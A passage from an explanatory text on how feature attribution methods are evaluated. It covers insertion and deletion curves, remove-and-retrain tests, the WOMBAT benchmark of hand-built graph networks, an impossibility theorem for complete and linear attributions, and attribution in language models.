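| C, A, B, D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, C, B, D | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C, D | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| D, C, A, B | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

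The insertion curve tests whether the top features are sufficient, and the deletion curve tests whether they are necessary. Neither is very sensitive here, since the last ranking puts the unused postcode first yet ties with one that starts with income and low debt.

For text, researchers often use two similar measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when we remove the top-ranked words, and sufficiency is the drop when we remove all the other words. All four measures require running the model on the kind of altered input that occlusion and RISE use to compute their scores. A raw gradient contains no information about such inputs, which puts it at a disadvantage on these measures.

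Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network directly to do well on these curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, adds a second network that ranks the pixels using the classifier's internal representation of the image. During training, they pick a random number *k*, keep the top *k* pixels, and replace the rest with zeros, blurred pixels or noise. They then adjust the second network to raise the classifier's probability for its original prediction. The average of that probability over *k* is the insertion area.

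One test compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. Each method's score was the area under the insertion curve, with missing pixels blurred, minus the area under the deletion curve, with removed pixels set to zero.

| Method | Based on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | removal | 0.494 |
| RISE | removal | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | gradients and activations inside the network | 0.390 |
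| Smooth Pixel Mask | removal | 0.386 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 0.374 |
| Raw gradient | gradients | 0.294 |

Ra-NEM's lead is expected, because its training used the same replacements as the test. More surprisingly, it came only fifth on VGG16, one of the four classifiers, where it scored 0.139 less than RISE. After training, Ra-NEM predicts a ranking without trying altered versions of the new image, so it is about 3,000 times as fast as RISE but can sometimes choose the wrong area.

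The size of the gap between gradient and removal methods depends on what replaces the pixels. On another classifier, ConvNeXt, RISE scored 0.128 higher than integrated gradients when the pixels were replaced with noise, but only 0.038 higher when they were blurred. The three methods in this check ranked in the same order both times.

A high score can show that a method finds small contrastive sets. When Møller and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros, ResNet-50's predicted class changed after they removed an average of 16.8% of the input for Ra-NEM, 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients. If zeros are allowed values, the pixels removed by that point form a contrastive set, and Ra-NEM's sets were the smallest on average. But this doesn't show that the classifier relied on those pixels in the original photograph, for the same reason that finding two dozen sufficient pixels doesn't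 show it.

The insertion and deletion areas also measure different things. In the loan table, the second and third rankings have the same insertion area but different deletion areas. Møller and colleagues prove that the two areas add up to 1 if both curves use the same replacement, which would make one area redundant. However, their deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked features first, so it runs the model on the same inputs as insertion does. The result doesn't hold for the usual deletion curve, which removes the highest-ranked features first.

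Scoring a single ranking at every size assumes that the best set of three features contains the best set of two, and so on. Suppose a model's score is 1 for applicants with a steady income and low debt, 0.6 for other applicants with a guarantor, and 0 for everyone else. The best single feature to keep is the guarantor, but the best pair is steady income and low debt, so no ranking can be best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic for many models.

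One variant of the measures for text, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, has a further weakness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, which can improve its result even if its ranking is no better. If a method gives 100 words an average score of 0.3, the test keeps about 30 of them. If every score is doubled, the test keeps about 60, although the ranking is the same.

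### Random groups of features

An older experiment by Ancona and colleagues tests whether the attributions of a group of features add up to the effect of removing the whole group, which requires no ranking. They call this condition Sensitivity-*n* for groups of *n* features. No method always meets it unless the model is linear, so they measured how close each method came. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of each size, from one feature to about 80% of the features, and computed the correlation between the sum of a group's attributions and the actual drop in the model's output when the group was removed. They averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset, using networks for handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

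Occlusion did best for small groups of features. It is correct by definition for groups of one, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew, and integrated gradients did better for large groups. On a very simple network for film reviews, all the methods had correlations near 1 at almost every group size, because the network behaved almost like a linear model.

The loan rule shows why the order can reverse. The approved applicant's occlusion scores are all zero, which is correct for single features but wrong for the pairs {A, C} and {B, C}, whose removal lowers the score by 1. The integrated gradients attributions of 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0 are wrong for single features, but their sums correlate with the true drops at 0.82 for pairs and 0.96 for groups of three.

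Ancona and colleagues saw the same reversal when they removed pixels from a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing them in the order given by integrated gradients lowered it more. So even in a test based on removal, a gradient method can predict the effect of removing many features better than a method that removes them one at a time. Both methods and the test used zeros, though, and a different replacement might have changed the result. On the largest network, Inception v3, the gradient methods were often wrong even about whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

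### Retraining on the remaining features

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network on what is left. If the ranking is good, the new network should be much less accurate. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) summarizes the earlier ROAR results, in which several attribution methods, including raw gradients, did no better than random rankings.

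Their own version, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of a ranking. It trains one network on images that keep only the top *k*% of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom *k*%, and sets the rest to zero. Then

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top pixels − accuracy with the bottom pixels

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the raw gradient and repeated each test five times. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

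| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | two hidden layers | positive | positive and much higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | two hidden layers | about the same as random for most *k* | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for *k* below 40 | mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | negative for *k* below 40 | mostly positive |

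Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction under the worst possible small change to the image. Allowing larger changes during this training raised DiffROAR on all four datasets. The raw gradient may therefore identify useful pixels poorly in an ordinary network but fairly well in one that resists small changes.

However, retraining measures the information in the remaining pixels, and the original network may not have used that information. The choice of pixels can also reveal the class, as it did in the experiments with reduced photographs. This could happen whether the remaining pixels are those with the largest or the smallest gradients. A negative DiffROAR therefore doesn't prove that the network relied on the pixels with the smallest gradients.

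Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. One half of each image, top or bottom, contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other half contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Even so, the gradients of standard networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

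When the digit was always in the top half, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only that half. Shah and colleagues concluded that features that matter in other images "leak" into an image's gradient. They proved this for a simplified dataset and very wide networks. For a smaller example, suppose a model takes ten inputs. Exactly one of the first five is +1 or −1, the other nine are 0, and the class is the sign of the nonzero input. The model can classify every case correctly by adding up the first five inputs, but its gradient is then 1 for all five, whichever one is nonzero.

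Removal identifies the right input in this version, since setting it to zero makes the sum zero and setting any other input to zero leaves the sum unchanged. Gradient times input identifies it too. The raw gradient correctly shows that changing any of the five inputs would change the sum, so it shows where evidence would matter. Shah and colleagues tested whether it also shows where the evidence is.

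### Networks with a known rule

In the *WOMBAT* benchmark, Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects a particular group of atoms, or motif, in a molecule. This removes the uncertainty about what the model is detecting. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. In a graph network, every atom repeatedly receives messages from the atoms bonded to it. Replacing an atom's features with zeros stops it from sending or receiving messages, which has the same effect as deleting it, so the problem of unfamiliar replacements largely disappears.

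The main measure is the AUROC, the chance that an explanation ranks a randomly chosen motif atom above a randomly chosen atom outside the motif. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Matuszek and colleagues tested each network with two versions of the readout, the final step that turns the atoms' values into a single score. Both versions lead to the same decisions on these molecules.

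| Method | Type | First readout | Second readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | gradient | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | removal | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | search for a group of atoms | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | learned mask | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | network that predicts a mask | 0.536 | 0.536 |

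To see why the readout matters, let p be the product of an atom's final values, which is positive only if that atom completes the motif. The first readout takes the largest p in the molecule. Increasing the values behind it increases the score, so the gradient is useful, but only for one copy of the motif. If the molecule contains a second copy, its atoms may get no credit. The second readout is

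1 − the product of max(0, 1 − p) over all atoms

If any atom has a p of at least 1, the product is zero and the score is exactly 1. The score is then saturated, so the software returns a zero gradient for every atom, but integrated gradients still works.

The raw gradient went from nearly perfect to useless after a change to a step that affects no decision, while the results of Shapley sampling stayed almost the same. This supports removal over raw gradients, but not over integrated gradients. With the second readout, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs, while Shapley sampling did so for two. Some of Shapley sampling's errors came from using too few samples, especially for large motifs.

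The two mask methods, PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, do badly for reasons specific to them. PGExplainer scores a bond using the final values of the two atoms it joins, and in these networks most of those values are zero, even inside the motif. For GNNExplainer, Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on one molecule, and none gave a correct explanation.

The benchmark's correct answer also differs from a minimal sufficient set. If a molecule contains two separate copies of the motif, either copy is sufficient, and a minimal contrastive set needs just one atom from each. *WOMBAT* counts every atom in both copies as correct, so an explanation that names only one copy scores lower, even though that copy is a minimal sufficient set.

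#### A network that misleads integrated gradients

Matuszek and colleagues then rebuilt one of the networks to make integrated gradients fail. The motif has three atoms: a carbon with one hydrogen, the oxygen double-bonded to that carbon, and the carbon's other neighbour. On the original network, which needs only one layer, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules that contained the motif.

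The new network has six layers: the first detects the parts of the motif, the next four pass the results along unchanged, and the last combines them. An atom can pass its result along only if it receives a signal from some neighbour. Every bonded atom sends this signal, so the requirement never affects a prediction. On the path from zero that integrated gradients uses, however, the signals are only partly on. A slightly stronger signal from an irrelevant neighbour then raises the score, so the method gives that neighbour credit. The method's average AUROC fell only to 0.97, but it ranked the atoms perfectly in just 7.6% of molecules.

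#### Why the benchmark doesn't pick a winner

A further test used a more conventional graph network, whose task was to detect a fluorine atom bonded to another atom, together with a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. The raw gradient did best, with an AUROC of 0.788. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and GNNExplainer all scored about 0.708, and Shapley sampling scored 0.649.

This network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, so replacing an oxygen atom with zeros changes nothing, and Shapley sampling and integrated gradients both miss it. The raw gradient attributed importance to oxygen only by accident, through entries that stand for other elements, and still produced a perfect ranking in only three of 9,999 molecules.

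Matuszek and colleagues warn strongly against using *WOMBAT* as a leaderboard. Its networks are hand-built, and the benchmark can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in trained networks. Its results also vary more within each family of methods than between families. With the second readout, the gradient methods range from 0.500 to 0.999, and the methods that use removals or masks range from 0.536 to 0.989.

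### An impossibility theorem

The tests so far check whether an explanation finds the right features. People also use attributions to predict the effect of a small change in a feature, for example whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two properties many researchers consider desirable can make an attribution useless for such predictions.

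Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to f(x) minus the average score on the baseline. Linearity applies to models that add up a separate term for each feature, and requires each feature's attribution to depend only on that feature's term.

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(r). Take the input x = 1 and the baseline r = 0.

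| Model | Behaviour near x = 1 | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | rises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 1) | flat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | falls | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | flat | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three models have the same attribution, although a small increase in x raises the first model's score, doesn't change the second's and lowers the third's. The second and fourth models are identical near x = 1 but have different attributions.

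Suppose we know only that the attribution is 1 and must say whether the score rises or falls. If we answer "rises" with probability q, we are right about the first model with probability q and about the third with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if we guessed without looking at the attribution. According to the theorem, no use of a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better. We can extend the construction to many features by having the model ignore all but one of them, since linearity then gives that feature the same attribution as before.

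The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the region we are asking about, as it does when we ask about values near 1 and the baseline is 0. It also assumes that the possible models include bent lines like those in the table, which ReLU networks can produce. The theorem covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. It doesn't apply to the yes/no loan form, whose features have only two values.

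This is a worst-case result, and a trained network might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average over simple models. One example is ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, the input is 1, and the baseline is equally likely to be 0.9 or −0.9. The slope at 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution is 0.19a − 1, which is positive only when a is above about 5.3. The two signs disagree for about 31% of models. In their general version, the signs disagree for more than a quarter of models, but this requires the baseline to average zero, a condition missing from the stated result. With a fixed baseline of 0.87, the signs in the example would disagree for only about 1% of models.

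They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested the methods on two tasks. The first was to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, within 10% of the feature's range. The second was to detect which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad, and LIME fitted to small changes around the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

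These tasks concern small changes, so they favour local methods, just as deletion curves favour removal. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the raw gradient succeeds if the changes are small enough. For the first three models in the table, the gradient is correctly 1, 0 and −1. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, which doesn't satisfy completeness in general. But with a single feature, occlusion also equals f(x) − f(r), so it gives all three models an attribution of 1. This correctly predicts that setting x to 0 would lower their outputs by the same amount.

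#### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on the inputs that the task is about. To find out whether a small change to a feature matters, we can try random values near its current one and see whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, this test never raises a false alarm, and with *n* random values within a distance δ it detects a change of size ε with probability

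1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^*n*

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels, such as a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of success takes about 20,000 runs. That is feasible, but testing a whole photograph this way is not, so we would first need some idea of which features to test.

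### Language models

For language models, removal usually means leaving out one sentence or passage of the prompt and measuring how much less likely the model's original response becomes. This leave-one-out score is an occlusion score for text, and it takes a lot of compute for long prompts and large models. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates it more than 300 times faster by reusing stored calculations, testing large blocks of text before their parts, and using a smaller model in place of the large one. Its approximation was closer to the true leave-one-out scores than those of earlier methods. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all of these scores at once. Matching leave-one-out scores is a reasonable goal for a faster way to compute them, but it can't show that those scores are better than gradients.

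Gradients take much less compute than removal, but they often predict its effects poorly. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a response to the texts in the prompt that produced it, reports that gradients were too noisy to do this well. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the effect of removing individual tokens (words or word pieces) in Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests this is because most tokens have attributions near zero, so noise largely determines their order. If so, integrated gradients may still be useful for finding the few tokens that matter most.

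Saturation is another possible reason. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that a language model's output can be almost flat around the current input, and even along the path that integrated gradients follows, while a moderate change to a token still alters it.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) gives clearer figures, but for parts of the network instead of words in the prompt. It compares the size of each part's gradient with the damage done by removing it, in transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences. The correlation was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting network it was −0.18. Some parts with small gradients were essential, while others with large gradients seemed unimportant when removed one at a time.

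In the same paper, removing all the parts with large gradients together did 14 times as much damage as would be expected from removing each one separately. The parts could compensate for one another's removal, so removing them one at a time had made them look less important than they were. The large gradients were arguably a better sign of their joint importance, although the paper presents the earlier result as a failure of gradients. The same could happen in a prompt if two passages state the same fact.
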